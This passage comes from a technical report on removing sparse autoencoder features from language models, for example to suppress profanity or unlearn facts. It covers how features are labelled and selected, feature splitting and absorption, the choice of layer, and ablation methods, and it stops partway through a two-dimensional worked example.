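# Removing sparse autoencoder features from a language model: effects on the quality of the text it writes

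## What it means to remove a feature from a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to split a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of parts, called features. Some features match concepts that a person can name, such as profanity or the Dart programming language. Researchers remove a feature by changing the model's internal activity while it writes, so that the feature no longer contributes to that activity. They do this to learn what the feature does or to keep a concept out of the text.

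Removing a feature may or may not make the model's writing worse. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used the same method to reduce toxic language in two small models. When they applied it at high strengths, GPT-2 Small, the older model, wrote almost entirely incoherent text, while Gemma-2-2B wrote about as well as before.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For any sequence of tokens it gives a probability to every token that could come next. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The new token joins the sequence and the model runs again on the longer text. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, write the probability of a whole text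 as a product of these steps:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i\mid w_0,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the token at step $i$ and $w_0$ is a fixed start marker. The procedure never corrects an earlier token.

Each token position in a language model has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back. This running vector is called the residual stream. Layers also contain attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. The vector after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Editing the vector partway through the stack changes the input to every later layer, and so can change those probabilities.

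### What a sparse autoencoder does

The obvious place to look for concepts is in the model's individual neurons, but these are hard to read: a single neuron often responds to inputs that seem to have nothing to do with each other, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains. An SAE looks for directions in the vector space instead, and it has many more directions to work with than the vector has numbers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. The encoder turns a residual vector $x$ into a list of feature activations $z$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the vector:

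$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one feature. With $d_i$ for the direction of feature $i$, the decoder equation becomes a plain sum:

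$$\hat{x}=b_{\text{pre}}+\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the SAE to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction. The other term is the sum of all the activations multiplied by $\lambda$, and it makes the activations sparse by pushing most of them to zero. The reconstruction suffers if $\lambda$ is too high, but if it is too low, so many features are active at once that none of them is easy to interpret. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain above zero. Gao and colleagues avoid both this shrinkage and the need to tune $\lambda$ by using a variant called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations, sets the others to zero and drops the sparsity penalty from the loss.

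SAEs vary a lot in how many features they have. The SAE in *DECODE* (2026) splits a vector of 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Very few features are active at any one token. In the SAEs studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), fewer than 60 are active at a time.

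In these terms, removing feature $i$ means taking its term $z_i d_i$ out of the sum before the vector goes on to the next layer. (Setting $z_i$ to zero does exactly that; other operations push the vector further, in the opposite direction.)

But the sum only approximates $x$. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's own vector with the output of their largest SAE, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the SAE misses, therefore contains information that the model uses. If some trace of a concept is in this error, removing features will not remove it.

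### Where the labels come from

Training produces features with numbers but no names, so people have to work out afterwards what each one responds to (*SAGE*, 2025). Because there are millions of features, they use another language model for most of this work. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model under study and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they chose 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and asked a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for a short description. One feature was active on phrases like "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its label describes movement or change, often a return or reversal. To test each label, they gave it to a scoring model, which had to use it to distinguish snippets that activate the feature from snippets that do not. Labelling a million features in this way cost about $200.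 Neuronpedia, a public website, collects such labels together with the activating texts. Goyal and colleagues used it to exclude irrelevant features before removing any from the model.

A feature's label depends on which snippets are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the most strongly activating snippets describe those snippets precisely but miss much of what else the feature responds to. Using snippets from the whole range of activation strengths can make the label too vague to be useful.

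Some labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every use of "stop" scored highly because the scoring method barely penalized it for being too broad. In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia's label for one feature was about web development instructions, but the feature responded to Dart, and texts written to fit the label did not activate it at all.

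### Why researchers remove features

Even an accurate label describes only the texts on which a feature is active, not what the feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. Researchers have to intervene on a feature and read the model's output to learn what the feature causes.

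*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes the usual check, which is to label a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly and then strengthen or weaken it at one typical setting. This often worked in the paper's experiments. Three small chat models repeatedly used a narrow vocabulary when asked open-ended questions such as what fascinates them, and suppressing a single feature cut the use of that vocabulary to between 9 and 40 per cent of its normal rate, depending on the model.

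Other features did not behave as their labels suggested. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer", and without any intervention 87.5 per cent of the model's answers about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Strengthening the feature to a high setting eliminated the disclaimers instead of producing more. At a middle setting, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. In Gemma-2-2B-it, subtracting a feature with a similar label replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", and the prose was still good. Someone who counted only disclaimers would have recorded a clean removal and missed the change in voice.

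The practical reason for removing features is to control what a model writes. Goyal and colleagues wanted their models to stop producing profanity and slurs but still be able to explain why slurs do harm. Removing features doesn't require retraining the language model, and the operator can inspect the texts that activate a feature before removing it. A causal test only needs the removal to change the output clearly, but a model that people will use must also keep writing well afterwards.

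### Concept suppression, fluency and coherence

Judging the removal of a feature requires three measurements. Concept suppression is how much less often, or less strongly, the target concept appears in the generated text. Fluency is how natural and grammatical each sentence is. Coherence is how well the sentences fit together, make sense and keep to the task.

In an invented example, the target is profanity and the model has to continue the words "The van pulled out without looking, and Marta".

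| Result | Continuation |
|---|---|
| No removal | leaned on the horn. "You damned idiot!" she shouted. |
| Concept gone, text good | leaned on the horn. "Watch where you're going!" she shouted. |
| Concept gone, fluency lost | leaned horn the on on. She shout the going the. |
| Concept gone, coherence lost | leaned on the horn. Herons usually nest near shallow water. |
| Concept still there | leaned on the horn. "You bloody fool!" she shouted. |

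A program that counts swear words would give the same perfect score to the polite Marta, the garbled sentence and the herons. Suppression alone is therefore weak evidence that the model still writes well, because a model that produces nonsense also stops swearing.

This report uses the definitions in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), where fluency is the quality of individual sentences and coherence is the quality of all the sentences together. The instructions for human raters in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) make much the same distinction, but many papers use the two words interchangeably. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) looked at how machine-translation research had measured fluency and found that human raters almost never received a definition. Goyal and colleagues report "fluency" on a scale that runs from incoherent to coherent.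 The fluency rubric in *MENLO* (2025) penalizes disconnected ideas, whereas the judge prompt in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) asks for a fluency rating that disregards coherence with the wider context. The heron continuation should score well under that prompt and badly under the MENLO rubric. Two papers can therefore both report that removing a feature preserved fluency while using different definitions of it, so the rating instructions are worth reading before the scores.

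### How damage builds up over a text

Removing a feature changes one vector at a time, but it can also affect the text that follows. If the edit changes which token the model picks, that token becomes part of the input for every later token. The model learned in pretraining to continue text written by people, and after a poor choice it has to continue text that contains an error. The less familiar that text is, the more likely the model is to make another poor choice.

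Arora and colleagues put limits on this effect for ordinary generation, with no edits involved. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error per token when the model continues human text, $T$ the number of tokens it generates, and $R$ the total error when it continues its own text. Then

$$T\epsilon\le R\le T^2\epsilon$$

At the lower limit, mistakes do not make later ones worse. At the upper limit they do, and doubling the length of a text quadruples the error. To see where a real model falls between these limits, Arora and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 20,000 openings from Wikipedia articles, up to a length of 512 tokens, and compared its choices with those of a version trained further on Wikipedia. The error grew faster than the length, at a rate they call near-quadratic. In absolute terms it stayed far below the upper limit. It was about 61 per cent above the lower limit under greedy decoding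 and 25 per cent above it under the most random sampling they tried. GPT-2 is an old and weak model, and they acknowledge a rival finding that language models can recover from their own mistakes.

Newer evidence still shows that what a model writes depends strongly on what it has already written. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated text endlessly from its own output. A second model sorted the passages into clean and degenerate, with "degenerate" covering both broken language and drift away from the story. The next passage was clean 82 per cent of the time after ten clean passages, but only 28 per cent of the time after ten degenerate ones, even though nobody was editing the model's activity at that point.

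An edit can also affect later tokens through the model's cache, even if it changes none of the words already written. As the model generates text, it stores the results of its attention computations for past tokens in this cache and uses them to compute each new token. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe how an edit at one layer affects the layers above it and, through the cache, later tokens. When the edit is repeated at every token, each new token is affected by its own edit and by the traces of all the earlier ones. They offer this as an intuition and did not measure it. It is consistent with a failure that *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) attributes to constant steering, in which the output repeats one word ("Since Since Since"). *LoopGuard* (2026) describes similar loops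 in the long outputs of unedited models, where the cache helps keep the repetition going once it has started.

How fast the damage grows depends heavily on the edit. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that steered Qwen3-8B towards a chosen concept over 20-turn conversations. With one common way of computing the steering direction, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36 to 10 per cent as the model became repetitive, compared with a fall from 93 to 80 per cent with the paper's own method.

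The direction of an edit can matter more than its size. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, added a vector as long as the residual vector to a small reasoning model, but only at paragraph breaks, and the model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on school mathematics. Adding the same vector with its sign reversed, at the same strength but on harder questions, made 55 per cent of answers run on to the length limit, compared with under 1 per cent without it. Both experiments add to the model's activity rather than remove from it, and neither uses SAE features, so they show what repeated edits can do but not how often feature removal has the same effects.

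The length of the test text therefore matters. Goyal and colleagues scored toxicity on continuations of at most 20 tokens, about one sentence. That is long enough to catch a model that breaks immediately, as GPT-2 Small did, but a gradual decline would hardly show. Gemma's steady scores are good evidence that it can still write a sentence as well as before, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for a page.

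## Choosing which features to remove

Goyal and colleagues chose between three and eight features from at least 16,000 at each layer they edited in Gemma-2-2B. Removing a feature that is active on profane text for a reason other than the profanity damages writing that should stay as it was, while missing a feature that carries part of the concept leaves that part in the text.

### From text to a ranked list

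Selection starts with two collections of text, one with the target concept and one without it. The researcher runs both through the language model, passes the residual vectors at one layer through the SAE and records how active each feature is at each token. Averaging over tokens gives two numbers per feature. Subtracting one from the other gives a contrast score, which Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, write as

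$$c_i=\bar z_i^{\text{target}}-\bar z_i^{\text{retain}}$$

Here $\bar z_i$ is the mean activation of feature $i$ on the target text or on the retain text, which is text the model should handle as before. Suppose the target is profanity and three invented features have these averages:

| The feature is active on | Mean on target text | Mean on retain text | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words in general | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
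| Quoted speech | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| One rare slur | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The quoted-speech feature is the most active of the three on profane text, because characters in stories often swear out loud. It is also active on polite dialogue, so the subtraction moves it down to second place. Someone who removed the top two features would still remove it and keep the slur feature, even though the slur feature is never active on the retain text and so looks like the safest one to remove. The slur feature scores low only because the slur is rare. A feature that activates with a strength of 20 on one token in a hundred has a mean of 0.2.

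For this reason many researchers also compare how often a feature is active. Goyal and colleagues fed a string of profane and derogatory terms through the SAE and listed the five most strongly active features and, separately, the ten active on the most tokens. The features chosen by frequency reduced toxicity more. They used no retain text for either list, so they had to check by hand for features like the one for quoted speech.

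The retain text determines what a contrast score measures. If the profane text comes from internet forums and the retain text from an encyclopedia, features for informal writing will score highly too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used two comparison pools to avoid this problem when they looked for the features behind Qwen3-1.7B's philosophical vocabulary. Pool A held 1,633 answers to open-ended questions that used the vocabulary, pool B held 367 answers to the same questions that did not, and pool C held 1,994 answers to practical requests such as recipes. Their score averages two contrasts:

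$$s_i=\frac{D_i^{AB}+D_i^{AC}}{2}$$

Here $D_i^{AB}$ is the feature's mean activation in pool A minus its mean in pool B, and $D_i^{AC}$ is the same difference for pools A and C. They rescaled each set of differences to the same spread so that neither dominates. A feature that only responds to open-ended questions has a high $D_i^{AC}$ but not a high $D_i^{AB}$. To see how much of the ranking was due to chance, they resampled the answers 500 times and counted how often each feature stayed in the top 50. They also shuffled the answers among the pools 200 times and recorded the largest difference that chance produced.

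### Where to cut the list

Hatua and colleagues selected the top 50 to 500 features by contrast score. Goyal and colleagues narrowed their lists by hand, using the Neuronpedia labels. They describe this as laborious and warn that it may miss features for context-dependent toxicity.

Steering with more features does not reliably work better. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B with between 100 and 1,500 top-ranked features. Success mostly rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell. They also tested 32 sets that combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets worked better than the top 100 features, so the ranking had left useful features out.

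Some of those low-ranked features pointed in nearly the same direction as a classifier trained to recognise the concept. Liu and colleagues therefore tried also selecting features whose decoder directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones. When they ranked features by difference in means, the wider selection raised the success rate on detoxification from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent in Llama-2-7B but left it at 73.8 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. Their method adds features of the wanted text as well as subtracting features of the unwanted text, so the gains may not carry over to removal alone.

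### Detecting a concept and producing it

All these scores, like the labels, reflect when a feature is active, not what it does to the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which track patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which affect the tokens it writes.

They measure both with the logit lens, a technique that multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its last vector into token scores. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on the list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly, and compute

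$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the best-placed token from the list, $r$ is its rank among all possible next tokens and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the feature turned up minus $P$ without.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues strengthened it, the text showed no relevant change until it became incoherent and repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of "hair". Strengthening it moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. In a random sample of 100 features per layer from two Gemma-2 models, most features scored high on one measure and near zero on the other.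 A search that relies on activating text will therefore find many features like the one for "primary".

Filtering features by output score improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark that combines ratings for the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-it, Arad and colleagues scored 0.55 with the filter and 0.29 without it. The headline gain is larger because it compares 0.55 with the 0.19 reported in the original benchmark paper. At layer 31, the filter raised the score from 0.39 to 0.47.

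*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* proposes another test, which measures how much strengthening a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Features chosen this way steered the model 53 per cent better on average than features chosen by output score. Across 90 SAEs, how easy the features were to describe correlated only weakly with how well they steered the model (a rank correlation of 0.30).

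These tests all strengthen a feature, but removing a feature changes nothing if it was already inactive. A feature could score highly as an output feature and still be inactive whenever the model swears. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested removal directly. Given the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. An activation-based method had selected 39 features for this type of question. Setting the top-ranked one to zero barely changed the probability, while setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the vector only a quarter as much.

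They picked this example after the fact, but they also give a general argument. Ordinary text shows how the output varies along only those directions in which the activations naturally vary, and an intervention can push the activation vector in a different direction. Two models could behave identically on all the observed text but react differently to that push. Activation scores alone therefore do not, in general, determine even whether the effect is positive or negative.

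The missing information is in the model's gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each number in the vector changes. For an edit $\Delta$ to the activations $H$, the predicted effect on an output $F$, here the log-probability of the right answer, is

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big]$$

For zero ablation, which sets the feature's activation to zero, the edit at each token is $-z_i d_i$, the feature's contribution with the sign reversed. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, Guo and colleagues found that the gradient-based estimate predicted the direction of the real effect in 91 to 97 per cent of the ablations that had any effect. A linear probe, fitted to predict the output from the feature's score at the last token, was right in 17 to 35 per cent. Part of that gap comes from features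 that are never active at the last token. The probe predicts no effect for them, and a prediction of zero counts as wrong.

Sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probes, in every combination of model and task. A larger effect can still be in the wrong direction, as it was with "Turkish", so anyone removing a concept also has to check the sign. All eleven tasks had one short correct answer, and nobody has shown that the advantage extends to free writing. Even so, the result favours using a contrast score to make a shortlist and then a gradient or a trial ablation to narrow it.

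Testing features one at a time can miss damage that appears only when several are removed together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three features from Qwen3-1.7B one at a time, and its recipes and repair instructions stayed intact. When they subtracted all three together, some of the recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of content. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 1 of 90 when they subtracted one of the features at double strength to match the total change to the vector. Their explanation is that when one feature is removed, the model makes up for it with the other two. The final set therefore needs to be tested as a whole, on text unrelated to the target.

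### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Even a well-chosen feature may cover only part of a concept. A concept that has one feature in a small dictionary may have two or more in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to the first letter of a word. In one SAE they found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Removing the first does not affect the capitalised words. To detect splits, they trained a classifier on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an extra feature clearly improved the classification.

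Splitting is fairly easy to notice because each part has a sensible label, but feature absorption is harder to spot. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on particular examples, and a more specific feature represents the general concept instead. For example, one feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B is active on most words that start with "s", but not on "short". "Short" has its own feature, and part of that feature's decoder direction matches the "starts with s" direction. Chanin and colleagues found that ablating the "short" feature reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than ablating any other feature. After they removed the "starts with s" part from the feature's direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

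The sparsity penalty in SAE training causes this absorption. Suppose the vector for "short" is the sum of two orthogonal unit vectors, one for the word itself and one for its first letter. An SAE with a separate feature for each needs two activations of 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. If the "short" feature points along the sum instead, a single activation of $\sqrt2$ reproduces the same vector with a penalty of about $1.4\lambda$. Training therefore favours absorption whenever one concept always occurs with another.

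In an experiment on profanity, a general swearing feature might not activate on a common swear word that has its own feature. Setting the general feature to zero would then have no effect at that word, and the model would go on using it. The general feature's label would not reveal this problem, because the texts that activate the feature most strongly would all fit the label. Running a list of individual swear words through the SAE would show any that activate none of the chosen features.

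Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wide and very sparse SAEs. Training methods have reduced absorption but not eliminated it. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30 per cent of the tokens in the training text with an ellipsis, so that concepts would appear together less regularly. On a score where higher means less absorption, the sparsest SAE for Gemma-2-2B rose from 90.8 to 94.6, but one with four times as many active features fell from 99.0 to 97.3.

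Narrower dictionaries have a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. Their paper, *Feature Hedging*, shows that an SAE with too few features mixes correlated concepts into one feature. Removing such a feature also removes part of a correlated concept. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of about 4,000 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,000.

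### Does a larger dictionary help?

Two experiments on removal give opposite answers. Hatua and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. They fine-tuned four models on these facts and trained SAEs with 4,000 to 64,000 features at every layer. Then they suppressed the features with the highest contrast scores for one author and measured selectivity:

$$S=\frac{\Delta_{\text{forget}}+\epsilon}{\Delta_{\text{retain}}+\epsilon}$$

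Each $\Delta$ is the rise in the model's loss, which is the average negative log-probability it assigns to the tokens of a given text. The numerator uses text about the target author, the denominator uses text about the others, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. A selectivity of 1 means that the removal raised the loss equally on both sets of text.

| Features in the dictionary | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
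|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped the two larger models a great deal but did not help GPT-2 Small. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary helps when it gives the target author features that the other authors do not share. As the dictionary grew, the overlap between features active on the target author's text and those active on the other authors' text, among the 2,048 features with the highest contrast scores, fell from 0.90 to 0.47 in GPT-2 Large but rose to nearly 1 in GPT-2 Small.

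Goyal and colleagues found the reverse for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. On a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity averaged 0.062 higher after steering with the best single feature from a 65K dictionary than with the best one from a 16K dictionary. They attributed this to feature splitting. When they subtracted the summed decoder directions of all the toxic features they had identified in the 65K dictionary, the gap shrank to 0.01 and the text stayed fluent.

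The number of features removed could explain the disagreement. If a larger dictionary splits a concept into ten parts, steering with one feature reaches a tenth of the concept, while suppressing hundreds probably reaches most of it and benefits from the finer division. The success of the summed directions fits this account. But Hatua and colleagues scaled the suppression by contrast score. The top feature kept about 2 per cent of its activation and the lowest-ranked one in the set kept all of it, so they may have effectively suppressed far fewer than 500 features. The experiments also differ in model, concept, type of SAE and method of removal. A direct test would remove one feature and then several hundred at each dictionary size. The smallest set in the TOFU experiment had 50 features, so it did not test the removal of a single feature.

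There are other reasons to be careful with the TOFU result. Selectivity is a ratio, so it can improve while the damage grows. In Llama with 4K features, removal raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text) by 8 on the target author and by 3 on the authors it was supposed to retain information about. With 64K features, the rises were 133 and 24. The models also differed in their sparsity penalty, whose weight shrank as the dictionary grew for GPT-2 but stayed fixed for Llama.

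The SAEs may also have inflated the selectivity. Hatua and colleagues replaced the model's vector with the SAE's output and did not add back the reconstruction error. They had trained the SAEs only on text about the retained authors, so the reconstruction may have been worse on text about the target author before they suppressed any features. A run with the SAE in place and no features suppressed would have shown how much of the effect this accounts for, but they do not report one.

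Above all, they measured loss on fixed text and never looked at what the models wrote. A high loss on the target author's facts could mean that the model now writes either a fluent wrong answer or gibberish. Goyal and colleagues scored generated text, although only up to 20 tokens of it, so their result is the more relevant of the two to writing quality.

### Which layer to edit

An SAE belongs to one layer, so choosing features also means choosing where to intervene. Arad and colleagues found input features mostly in the first half of the Gemma-2 models and output features in the last third. Scores on both measures were low in the layers between. This suggests editing late layers to change which words the model produces. *AlignSAE* (2025) compared feature activations across all 12 layers of GPT-2 and chose layer 6, because the early layers mostly handled individual tokens and did not yet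 represent abstract concepts.

An edit can also be made at too late a layer. In the first-letter experiments on Gemma-2-2B, attention had copied the letter to the position where the model answers by about layer 17 of 26, and ablating features at the original word after that layer had little effect. Edits at late layers therefore probably need features that are active where the model is about to write the concept, not only where it has just read it.

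These studies don't give a general rule for choosing a layer. Hatua and colleagues tested every layer of four models and found large differences between layers, but no pattern that held across models. Goyal and colleagues tried one middle and one late layer in each model and warn that other layers might give different results. Until someone finds a pattern, researchers have to search over layers. They should use different prompts for the search and the final evaluation, because the best of 26 layers may look good partly by luck on the prompts used to choose it.

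## Carrying out the removal

At the chosen layer, the researcher's code edits the residual vector $x$ at each token before passing it on. The usual methods all move the vector along the feature's decoder direction:

$$x'=x-a\,d_i$$

They differ only in the amount $a$, which can vary from token to token. In the table, $z_i$ is the feature's activation at the token, $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive numbers that the researcher chooses, and $d_i$ has length 1.

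| Operation | Amount $a$ | Where the feature is active | Where it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $z_i$ | Takes out the feature's contribution | No change |
| Clamping to $-c$ at every token | $z_i+c$ | Takes out the contribution and pushes the vector $c$ further | Pushes the vector by $c$ |
| Clamping to $-c$ only where active | $z_i+c$ if $z_i>0$, otherwise 0 | Takes out the contribution and pushes the vector $c$ further | No change |
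| Constant subtraction | $\alpha$ | Pushes the vector by $\alpha$ | Pushes the vector by $\alpha$ |
| Conditional subtraction per input | $\alpha$ if any token in the input passes a threshold, otherwise 0 | Pushes by $\alpha$ if any token passed | Pushes by $\alpha$ if any token passed |
| Conditional subtraction per token | $\alpha$ if this token passes the threshold, otherwise 0 | Pushes by $\alpha$ if the activation is high enough | No change |
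| Projection | $x\cdot d_i$ | Takes out everything along the direction | Takes out everything along the direction |

### Zero ablation and clamping

Zero ablation works for one feature or for a whole set $S$. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives the general formula:

$$x'=x-\sum_{i\in S}z_i\,d_i$$

A feature is inactive at most tokens, so setting it to zero leaves most of the vectors in a text unchanged. Zero ablation also doesn't require choosing a strength, which is why Li (2026) used it to compare features from different SAEs in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*.

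Clamping fixes the activation at a chosen value, so zero ablation is the same as clamping to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) clamped features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet at every token of every input. An SAE's encoder never produces a negative activation, but a researcher can still multiply the decoder direction by a negative number. One feature in Claude was active on errors in code. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to a large negative value and gave the model code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. A negative clamp can therefore do more than delete information about a concept.

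Some researchers usually had to clamp features to values outside their normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because several related features tend to be active together, so changing one leaves the others in place. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, likewise had to set features to negative values to remove knowledge of biology, because setting them to zero had no noticeable effect.

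Farrell and colleagues clamped features to a fixed negative value only where they were active, which leaves unrelated text unaffected. They also tried multiplying the activation by a negative number. The two methods removed a similar amount of knowledge, but clamping had fewer side effects, especially when several features were changed at once. One plausible reason is that multiplication makes the strongest activations extreme. Multiplying by −10 turns activations of 2 and 10 into −20 and −100, while a clamp can set both to −20.

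Another variant, mean ablation, replaces the activation $z_i$ with a fixed reference value $r$, such as the feature's average. Guo and colleagues define the resulting change to the vector as $(r-z_i)d_i$. Where the feature was inactive, this adds a little of the concept, so mean ablation is better suited to testing what a feature does than to keeping a concept out of the text.

### Constant and conditional subtraction

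Constant subtraction uses the same $\alpha$ however active the feature is. Goyal and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the feature's maximum activation on the SAE's training data, multiplied by a strength between 0.5 and 2.5. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose numbers to suit each model and applied them at every token of the prompt and answer. The same number can make a much larger edit in one model than in another, because residual vectors differ in length. At the layers they edited, the average residual vector had a length of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B-it and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Subtracting 10 would barely change Qwen's vector but would move Llama's by more than a quarter of its length.

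When several features are subtracted at the same strength, the total change has length

$$\alpha\,\Big\lVert\sum_{i\in S}d_i\Big\rVert$$

Subtracting three directions at right angles to each other, each with strength $\alpha$, produces a combined shift of about $1.73\alpha$. The shift was $1.91\alpha$ for the three Qwen features that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted together, because their directions overlap slightly. Goyal and colleagues were concerned that subtracting several features at once would degrade the text, so in their constant-subtraction runs they used one feature at a time and reported the best.

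Constant subtraction also changes text that has nothing to do with the concept. To limit this, Goyal and colleagues tested two conditional versions. With $x_t$ for the vector at token $t$, both have the form

$$x'_t=x_t-\alpha\,m_t\,d_i$$

where $m_t$ is either 1 or 0. In the per-token version,

$$m_t=1\quad\text{if}\quad w_i\cdot x_t>\theta_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's row in the encoder matrix and $\theta_i$ is a tenth of the feature's maximum activation. In the per-input version, $m_t$ is 1 at every token if any token in the input passes the test. If a prompt contains one swear word followed by a request for a recipe, the per-input version edits the whole recipe, while the per-token version edits only the tokens that pass. The test as written omits the encoder's offset $b_{\text{enc}}$, so a token can pass even when the SAE would give the feature an activation of zero.

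Methods that act only where the feature is active can act too late. If a profanity feature is active only on swear words themselves, it is inactive at the preceding token, where the model predicts the swear word. Zeroing the feature, or subtracting it per token, then cannot prevent that word and can affect only what follows. Constant subtraction avoids this problem because it also applies at the preceding token.

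### Projecting out the direction

Projection removes everything that points along the feature's direction:

$$x'=x-(x\cdot d_i)\,d_i$$

The dot product $x\cdot d_i$ measures how far the vector extends along $d_i$, and the edit sets it to zero. The formula doesn't use the encoder or the feature's activation, so it works for any direction, including one that didn't come from an SAE. But it also removes anything that other features and the reconstruction error contribute along that direction, even at tokens where the target feature is inactive.

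### An example in two dimensions

Two invented features are enough to show how these operations differ. The swearing feature has the direction $(1,0)$ and the anger feature has the direction $(0.6,0.8)$. At a token where a character swears angrily, their activations are 2 and 5, so (leaving out the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$) the SAE's reconstruction is

$$2\,(1,0)+5\,(0.6,0.8)=(5,4)$$

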